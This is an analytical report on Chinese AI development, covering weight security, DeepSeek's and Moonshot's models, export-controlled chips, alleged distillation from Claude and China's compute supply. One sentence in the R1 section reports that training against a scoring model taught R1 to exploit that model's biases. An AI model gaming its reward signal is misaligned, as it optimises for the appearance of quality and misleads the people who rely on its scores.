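SL4 and SL5 are much more demanding than the lower security levels. RAND expects a company to put security ahead of keeping its service running, even if that means refusing to connect an outside device to an isolated network when a critical fault needs fixing. Some of the changes could take years, because they affect how companies build data centres. SL5 would probably also require help from the national security agencies.

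Experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some said that no model is secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests a compromise in which more people can use the weights for research, but only through an interface that doesn't let them copy the file. This also seems a better answer to the senators' concern about insiders than counting Chinese nationals, because it guards against dishonest employees of any nationality.

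If companies secure their weights, Chinese intelligence may try to steal the companies' methods instead. Methods are harder to protect because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the information so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels of protection, companies might have to restrict researchers' travel and what they say to one another. Researchers who share ideas less freely will probably have fewer good ones, and it is hard to see how a company could avoid this entirely.

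## DeepSeek V3 and R1: building with restricted chips

Chinese developers have also trained strong models without using anyone else's weights. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, which released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. DeepSeek published the weights of both models and described their training in detail. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

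DeepSeek trained both models on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia designed the chip for China after an American rule in October 2022 limited how fast the most powerful chips could exchange data. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 sold elsewhere, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to the H800.

### How V3 saves computing power

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Each token passes through 61 layers. In all but the first three, most of the parameters are in 256 small networks called experts. A router scores these experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, plus a shared expert that handles every token. The layer then combines their outputs.

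Training compute depends on the parameters that a token passes through, so each token takes about as much compute as it would in an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters. The other parameters still take up memory. At one byte per parameter, the whole model needs nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

If the router sent too much work to a few experts, the chips holding them would fall behind while others sat idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones after each training step.

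DeepSeek also had to move tokens between chips, because it spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines. Communication would have taken about as long as computation, and the H800's slow links presumably made this worse. DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to at most four machines and wrote a schedule that computes on one batch of text while another is in transit. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip for moving data.

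Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory and in theory double the speed. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so one unusually large number can force the software to round many small ones to zero. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small groups and gave each group its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also kept running totals in a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

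V3 also needs less memory when people use it. Models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, and they store numbers for each token to avoid recomputing them. With V3's dimensions, the standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer, but V3 compresses them to 576. For a text of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this cuts the memory from 400 gigabytes to 7. Other developers also have ways to reduce this memory, so V3's advantage over its rivals was smaller than that.

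*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip hours, while training Llama took 30.84 million on the better H100, about 11 times as many. V3 still scored higher on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The mixture of experts could therefore explain almost all of the difference in chip hours, and the 8-bit arithmetic may have made up for the slow links and the extra traffic. DeepSeek refined the mixture of experts, a version of which Google researchers had published years earlier.

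### R1's training on checkable answers

For R1, DeepSeek took V3's base model and trained it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a single final result or code with test cases. DeepSeek explains the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earns a reward for a right answer and another for setting out the reasoning in the required format. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

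advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then counting only the reward for correctness, which is 1 or 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt therefore has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

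DeepSeek trained the model, called R1-Zero, without showing it how to solve the problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. It also learned to write much longer solutions and check its own work. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples and alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation.

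The method works only for questions with checkable answers. For other questions, DeepSeek used another model to score R1's answers, and found that too much of this training taught R1 to exploit the scoring model's biases.

The main training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than twelve days in total on 512 H800s. Export controls can hardly stop a company from getting 512 chips for twelve days. But R1 needed a strong base model, V3, which DeepSeek had trained on four times as many chips for almost two months.

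### The $5.6 million

DeepSeek assumed that an H800 costs $2 an hour to rent:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5.576 million

R1 took another 147,000 hours, or $294,000. The first figure became famous as the price of a frontier model, although DeepSeek had written in the same report that it covered only the official training of V3. It leaves out:

- research, including all the earlier experiments with the model's design, methods and data
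- failed runs before the final one, which DeepSeek says went smoothly
- the staff's salaries
- the purchase of the hardware (at an assumed $30,000 per chip, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, before the network and the building)
- collecting and cleaning the data, and training the R1-type model that supplied V3 with examples of reasoning

Cottier and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini include some of these items, so they aren't comparable with DeepSeek's figure. A valid comparison is with Llama's chip hours, which would have cost about $62 million at $2 each.

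Some people doubted DeepSeek's hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They look plausible, though. V3's size is public, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb

training compute ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Spread over the 2.664 million hours of pre-training, this comes to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. That is normal for a well-run cluster and almost the same as the rate calculated from Llama's hours. The check still depends on DeepSeek having reported the number of tokens truthfully.

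Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out seven months after V3. That is about 150 times as much as DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek had shown that it could train a model comparable to the leading ones of 2024 on a small budget, but American companies were already spending far more on their next models.

### Two readings of January 2025

R1 set off a debate about American chip controls. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come close to the best American models using chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues more cautiously that even the most effective hardware controls can't completely stop progress, because better methods can partly replace better chips. OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models complicated the debate, though DeepSeek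 has said it did not intentionally use data generated by OpenAI.

Defenders of the controls replied that Nvidia could still sell the H800 legally until the rules tightened in October 2023. In their view, V3 showed what a company could do with chips from the period when the controls were loose, and a shortage would follow as those chips aged. The R1 paper partly fits this account. DeepSeek tested its methods on a smaller model using Nvidia's A100, which the October 2022 rule already covered, so it probably had stock from before the rule.

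The defenders also argued that efficiency gains help developers with more chips the most. Suppose a new method makes every chip three times as productive. A developer with 2,000 chips can then do the work of 6,000, and one with 100,000 can do the work of 300,000. The absolute gap triples, but the ratio stays at 50 to 1. If the difference in model quality depends mainly on that ratio, as the slow returns to extra compute suggest, the new method leaves the lag about the same.

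Efficiency gains still help the smaller developer reach any fixed level of ability sooner. A government that wants to keep a particular ability, such as skill in cyberattacks, out of China should therefore worry more about these gains than one that only wants American companies to stay ahead.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. Both can work with a million tokens at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for a text of that length, Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the attention memory that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed. These savings matter to a company that is short of chips to serve its customers.

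| Model | Released | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | not public | not public | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
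| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

(The figure for Grok 4 is Epoch AI's. The others come from the rule of thumb and leave out post-training.)

Training Flash took about a quarter less compute than training V3, yet DeepSeek says Flash's base model beats V3.2's on most benchmarks. Training Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, but only a fiftieth of the amount estimated for Grok 4.

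DeepSeek estimates that Pro is 3 to 6 months behind the best models in reasoning, just below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is unusually modest for a company's assessment of its own model, but it may still be slightly optimistic. DeepSeek rates Pro about equal to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on tasks in which a model works through many steps with software tools. K2.6 scores only just above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 was eight months old when V4 came out.

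DeepSeek had also lost its lead in China as domestic rivals released competitive models, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*.

### The chips that trained V4

At the launch, DeepSeek did not specify whether it had trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Huawei, which makes Ascend AI chips, said DeepSeek had used its chips for part of Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Neither company seems to have disclosed how much.

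In November 2026, Will DePue published evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that DeepSeek used a different chip for V4. A developer begins training by filling the model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the originals. DePue recovered these traces from published weights and searched for the chip and starting settings that would reproduce them. V3 matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H800. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Companies need an American licence to export Blackwell chips to China, and nobody has reported one.

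The match looks strong. DePue expected the strongest match arising by chance in his search to reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands above random variation). For each model he links to Blackwell, the strongest evidence ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For Flash, he reproduced the result on a real Blackwell chip.

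But the fingerprint only identifies the chip that generated the starting numbers. DeepSeek could have generated them on one chip and trained on others, though it had no obvious reason to. Unemployment Labs estimates that training Pro on Blackwell would have taken 2,000 to 2,500 chips running for two to three months. Huawei's claim could still be true, for instance if DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of Flash's post-training. The fingerprint also doesn't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them, so it can't establish that anyone broke the law.

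Other teams have since trained V4 further on Huawei's hardware. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's claim that a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips handled the post-training of Pro. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) is a technical paper on similar work. If the claim holds, Ascend chips can adjust every parameter of a very large model. It wouldn't show how DeepSeek originally trained V4, and pre-training takes far more compute. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at running models but still struggle with training them.

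DeepSeek may try to train its next flagship model, V5, on Chinese chips from Huawei's Ascend series. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to a Chinese newspaper's unnamed industry sources. The Ascend 950 would be the core hardware, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026).

### The chips that run V4

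Within hours of V4's launch, Huawei announced that the model could run on its clusters of Ascend 950 chips. DeepSeek had tested one of V4's central programs, which overlaps computation and communication, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and found it at least 1.5 times as fast as strong alternatives. Nvidia also promotes V4 for its Blackwell chips. Because the weights are public, whoever runs the model chooses the chip, and a company outside China can use Blackwell freely.

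DeepSeek didn't have enough good chips for its own service. According to The Daily Star, it said Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and it expected Pro's price to drop sharply once Huawei had delivered more Ascend 950 clusters. Pro uses fewer than four times as many parameters per token as Flash, so the price difference probably reflected the chip shortage as well as the cost of the computation.

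### Which reading has held up better

DeepSeek's own statements mostly support the defenders of the controls. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money wasn't the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him. A year after V3, DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening. It blamed this partly on too little compute for post-training, and attributed the model's narrower knowledge to less total training compute. It based its estimate of V3.2's running costs on the prices of H800s, the same chips it had used to train V3. V4's price and the limits on free users in November 2026 also point to a shortage.

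DeepSeek acted as if it were short of chips, setting a high price and daily limits even though both drive customers away. This supports its claim of a shortage, which would be weaker evidence alone because a company can blame a chip shortage for problems that have other causes.

R1's reasoning training used about 5% as many chip hours as training V3, but DeepSeek later devoted a larger share of its resources to post-training. For V3.2, it spent more than 10% of the cost of pre-training on post-training. Reasoning training gave developers another way to use chips, even though it had seemed to make them less important.

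People who thought the controls had failed can cite V4 as evidence. Three and a half years after the first rule, DeepSeek was by its own account still only several months behind, and it had used a small fraction of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The controls have not kept China from building a model near the frontier. They have probably made such models later and scarcer, which may have been their purpose, but nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted.

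The Blackwell evidence weakens both arguments. If DeepSeek trained V4 on those chips, V4 doesn't show that a Chinese developer can keep up without the newest American hardware. The defenders would also have been wrong to expect DeepSeek to be left with its ageing H800s, because it had found a way to use the chips that the rules were meant to deny it.

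## Kimi K3: how close it came and how much distillation explains

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, twelve weeks after DeepSeek previewed V4, and published its weights ten days later. K3 came closer than V4 to the best American models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Claude Fable 5, one of the two strongest models on sale at the time. If he was right, K3 is weaker evidence of Chinese engineering ability.

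### Size and design

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model yet. It is a mixture of experts like DeepSeek's V3, but it routes each token to 16 of 896 experts, compared with 8 of 256 in V3. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot's previous generation had 1 trillion parameters and used 32 billion per token (*Kimi K2*, 2025).

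Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. K3 uses this kind of attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 have a fixed-size memory that is updated at each token by slightly fading the old contents and adding something new, so their computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. Because a fixed-size memory can't hold everything, every fourth layer still has access to all earlier tokens. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) confirms this layout from the configuration file that Moonshot released with the weights. The design helps K3 handle a million tokens at once.

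Moonshot also changed how the layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, and by the ninetieth layer the early results are heavily diluted. K3 groups its layers into eight blocks, and each layer can draw more from some earlier blocks than from others.

Moonshot AI claims in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that these changes, together with better "training and data recipes", made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, meaning that K2's design would have needed about 2.5 times as much compute to reach the same quality. Outsiders can't fully check this because Moonshot has not disclosed the size or sources of its training data, as NVIDIA notes on its page for the model.

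The missing figure also makes it hard to say how much compute K3 took. If Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, then by the rule of thumb

training compute ≈ 6 × 104 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about seven times K2's training compute and about a twenty-fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. On this assumption, K3 improved on K2 more through a larger training run (a factor of 7) than through greater efficiency (a factor of 2.5).

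The post-training also used distillation, but the teachers were Moonshot's own models. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialists, one for each of three levels of effort in general questions, coding and work with software tools. It then combined them into one model by having that model write its own answers and rewarding each token according to the probability the relevant specialist assigned to it. Moonshot could do this because it had the specialists' weights, whereas customers cannot see Claude's token probabilities.

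### K3's scores

Moonshot admitted at the launch that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The model card gives these results, among others:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
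| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a command line | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| FrontierSWE | Hard software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a desktop computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | Professional office work | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1593 |

Outside the vision tests, the card gives scores for both K3 and Fable 5 on 33 benchmarks, and K3 wins 13. Against Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, K3 loses only two of 35. The differences are often small. On GDPval-AA, which uses chess-style ratings, K3 trails Fable 5 by 61 points, which means it should win about 41% of their head-to-head comparisons.

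Some of K3's wins over Fable 5 are doubtful. When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs that K3 won by 42 to 35. Moonshot AI acknowledges that these substitutions may have lowered Fable 5's score. K3 also ran at maximum effort on every test. But testing K3 in Moonshot's own coding program doesn't seem to have raised its scores much, since on one benchmark it scored 67.5 there and 67.3 in a neutral program.

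Independent testers broadly agreed with Moonshot but differed on K3's exact ranking. According to Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* (2026), only Fable 5 ranked above K3 in Vals AI's overall results, with GPT-5.6 Sol lower down, whereas Artificial Analysis rated K3 about level with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

K3 did worse at attacking computer systems. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that a British test found its cyber skills far behind those of frontier models, and that its mathematics was also weak. Moonshot's technical report fits this. K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, but it failed to produce a working attack in 75% of cases on tasks that required taking over an operating system's core (arxiviq, in *Kimi K3*).

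K3 was not especially cheap either. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this with R1, which DeepSeek had priced as a discount substitute. K3 could still cost less per task, however, and arxiviq reports that it cost $2.03 per task on BrowseComp, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

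### How many months behind

SCSP puts K3 at 158 on the ECI and Fable 5 at 163. Epoch AI puts GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026, at 167. The top score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so the gap in months is

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

Five points are then about four months, and nine points a little over seven.

Another way to measure the lag is to find the last American model that K3 would have matched. That model is GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2 in April 2026, so the lag is about three months. This estimate is lower because the American frontier rises in jumps. It gained about five points in the roughly two months between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, twice the usual pace.

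| Measure | Chinese model | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, date of a matching model | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5 | about 3 |
| ECI, points converted to time | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | about 4 |
| ECI, points converted to time | Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 to 8 |
| Preliminary, unofficial ECI | Kimi K3 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | about 6 |
| Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of pre-training quality | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | about 8 |
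| UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Closed frontier models | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |

The estimates differ partly because they compare different models. Astra came out seven weeks after K3, so the seven months include time after K3's release in which it did not change. Another Chinese model may have been stronger than K3 when Astra came out. The two government estimates are for an earlier Chinese model.

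They also measure different skills. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* that open models do relatively well on the fairly short tasks in the British tests, and less well on longer ones. He put the overall gap at at least four months and most likely six, with post-training closer to the frontier and pre-training further behind. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked only at the base model. He judged it about halfway between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but his estimate depends on guesses about models whose size Anthropic doesn't publish.

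At launch, K3 seems to have been four to six months behind the frontier for general use and further behind in offensive cyber skills. It didn't clearly speed up Chinese progress. Mowshowitz points out that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and he thinks the result is about what one would expect from a Kimi model of this size.

The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed unevenly. SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's chart puts it at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. A strong Chinese release narrows the gap until the next American one widens it again, so the gap is unusually small when measured on the day of a Chinese launch.

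### Whether Moonshot could have used Fable 5

Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, which could switch between access routes to avoid detection, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. He also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI said Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, but gave neither an amount nor a date. Fable 5 was on sale for only a short time before K3 came out:

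- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5
- 12 June: Anthropic withdraws it after the US government intervenes
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns
- 16 July: Moonshot launches K3, complete with benchmark scores
- 26 July: Moonshot publishes the weights

Moonshot therefore had about 18 days of possible access before the launch, three in June and the rest from 1 July, after a gap of almost three weeks. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, left out the June days when he joked that the company had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". He was also answering a stronger claim than Kratsios had made, since a company can distil from a model without training only on that model's answers.

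Xian is right about pre-training. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would take about 60 days to perform the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated above, and post-training would take more time. Moonshot must have finished most or all of the pre-training before Fable 5 was released.

By contrast, post-training a model to imitate worked answers takes little data and compute. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, puts a typical dataset at around a million prompts. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot's campaigns against Claude averaged 250,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected 750,000 answers from Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, if it had been ready on the first day. If each answer were 5,000 tokens long, training K3 on them once would take about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP,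 or under two hours on 1,000 chips.

The later stages take much longer. Lambert describes imitation as only the start of a long process of filtering more data and running extensive reinforcement learning. Moonshot had to train nine specialists and merge them. It had 34 days to do this with answers from June, which is tight but perhaps possible, and 15 days with answers from July, which seems enough for a late correction at most. Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher.

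The agencies may have classified evidence of something more. They may also have counted data that Moonshot collected for later updates to K3. Moonshot was still adding features after the launch, and a wave of extraction attempts against OpenAI peaked on 24 and 25 July. But Anthropic, which can see its own traffic, said Moonshot's campaigns targeted the Opus models. On the public evidence, Fable 5 could have contributed at most some late post-training data.

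### Signs of Claude in general

The evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude is much stronger. Soon after the launch, users shared a screenshot of K3 introducing itself as Claude, and The Insider reports that a statistical analysis by Greenblatt found it did so in a significant share of its answers. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict Claude's text will pick up phrases that recur in it. Claude's text is all over the internet, so a developer could train on some of it without running a distillation campaign. But deliberate distillation is the more likely explanation, given the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot.

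Some observers also take K3's weaknesses as a sign of distillation. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from a Claude model that refuses cyberattack requests, K3 would have had few good examples of such work to learn from. That could explain its poor results in the British test, but not why it was also weak at mathematics, which Claude doesn't refuse to do. Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on both skills.

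Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable 5, clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story". The dates make the claim about Fable 5 doubtful, but the rest seems right.

Moonshot's explanation, that K3's performance comes from changes to the architecture, is also incomplete. The company published the architecture and much of the software, so other developers can test whether the design works. But the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency it claims also reflects its data recipes, which could include answers from Claude. The larger training run probably contributed more than either the architecture or Claude's answers. K3 is almost three times the total size of Kimi K2.6, which came out three months earlier, and scores about six points higher. The frontier was gaining fewer than four points every three months at the time.

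### Experiments on what distillation transfers

Nobody outside Moonshot can retrain K3 without Claude's answers to see what changes. Researchers have run controlled experiments on smaller models, though.

The best-known early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned its confident style without most of its ability. The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training data covered that particular task. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

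Those students were trained on finished answers from a model that did not reason at length. In January 2025 DeepSeek tested the effect of including the teacher's reasoning. It trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, with no teacher, and another only to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1.

| Benchmark | 32B model, reinforcement learning alone | 32B model, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
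|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics competition) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Distillation produced higher scores on every test and took far less computing power. But the 26-point difference on the AIME can't be applied to a model like K3, because a strong enough base model can learn much of this reasoning without a teacher. R1-Zero reached 77.9% without one, starting from V3's base model, which is about 20 times as large as the Qwen model. K3's base model is more than four times as large as V3's.

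The base model also limits how much the student can learn. DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen models on the same examples, and the one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9% on the AIME. None of the distilled models matched R1 on that test. Further training with reinforcement learning would probably have improved them, but DeepSeek did not include it in this comparison. The figures also exclude the cost of making R1.

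Later work showed that the strongest teacher isn't always the best one. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to assemble reasoning data. Their student models learned more from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, than from R1, although R1 scores higher on the benchmarks. With 1.2 million examples from QwQ, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 53% on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Lambert cites this line of work as a reason to doubt that Chinese developers depend on the newest Claude.

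Distillation also transfers agent skills, the ability to work through many steps with software tools. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixing bugs in real programs. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 500 successful recordings, which raised the share of bugs it fixed in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, from 7% to about 21%. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on about 5,000 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reached 40%. The two teams used different teacher models and different software around the Qwen model, so the extra recordings may not fully explain the higher score.

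That is a large gain for very little data, which is presumably why the Chinese campaigns concentrate on coding and tool use. But the Qwen model started with a score near zero on this test. A developer whose model already fixes most of the bugs has much less to gain from a teacher model. These studies also all used student models far smaller than K3.

### Whether a follower can overtake

Distillation mainly shortens the early part of post-training. Lambert thinks it helps most when a developer enters a new field in which American companies are far ahead, and gives CritPt's physics problems as an example. Training on a few thousand good solutions can get a model to sometimes solve such problems by itself, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further. K3 scored 23.4 on CritPt, against 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Moonshot either hadn't done this for physics or hadn't got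 far with it.

Lambert believes that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. That view doesn't fit very well with the anonymously sourced reports that better safeguards had slowed Moonshot and Z.AI. Both could be true if the companies can manage without Claude but had planned their work around having it. Moonshot AI says that in the last stages of K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the optimisation of the low-level code for its chips. A developer with a model that good can produce much of its own training data.

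Distillation does not provide a base model or chips. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of the launch because it was short of computing power.

Distillation alone is also a poor way to overtake a competitor. A company can only start distilling a teacher model once it is on sale, and by then the teacher's developer has usually begun work on a successor. If collecting the answers and training on them takes three months, a company that relied only on distillation would always be at least three months behind. Distillation also helps less as the student catches up, because a model gains little from training on the answers of one that is no better.

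A student model can surpass its teacher in particular skills if it also learns from other sources. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct answers, so the teacher's ability doesn't limit the student's. A student can also combine what it learns from several teachers with different strengths. These methods may explain why K3 beat Fable 5 on some benchmarks. To lead overall, Moonshot would need better training methods than the American companies or a comparable amount of compute. By the estimates above, Grok 4 was trained a year earlier than K3 with about 25 times as much compute.

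## Nvidia and Huawei chips inside China

To match the compute behind Grok 4, Moonshot would need far more chips than it seems to have, and chips are scarce throughout China.

### How much computing power China has

Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's top speed with 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, which was Nvidia's leading chip when it came out in 2022. At the end of 2025, China had very roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside its borders.

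| Origin | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from American companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | about 700,000 | not available |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first row comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the last from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million for legal purchases and Chinese production together, and the middle row is that total minus the first row. If these estimates are right, smugglers have brought more computing power into China than American companies have ever sold there legally.

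Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Customs records suggest that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk estimates about an eighth, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), but includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

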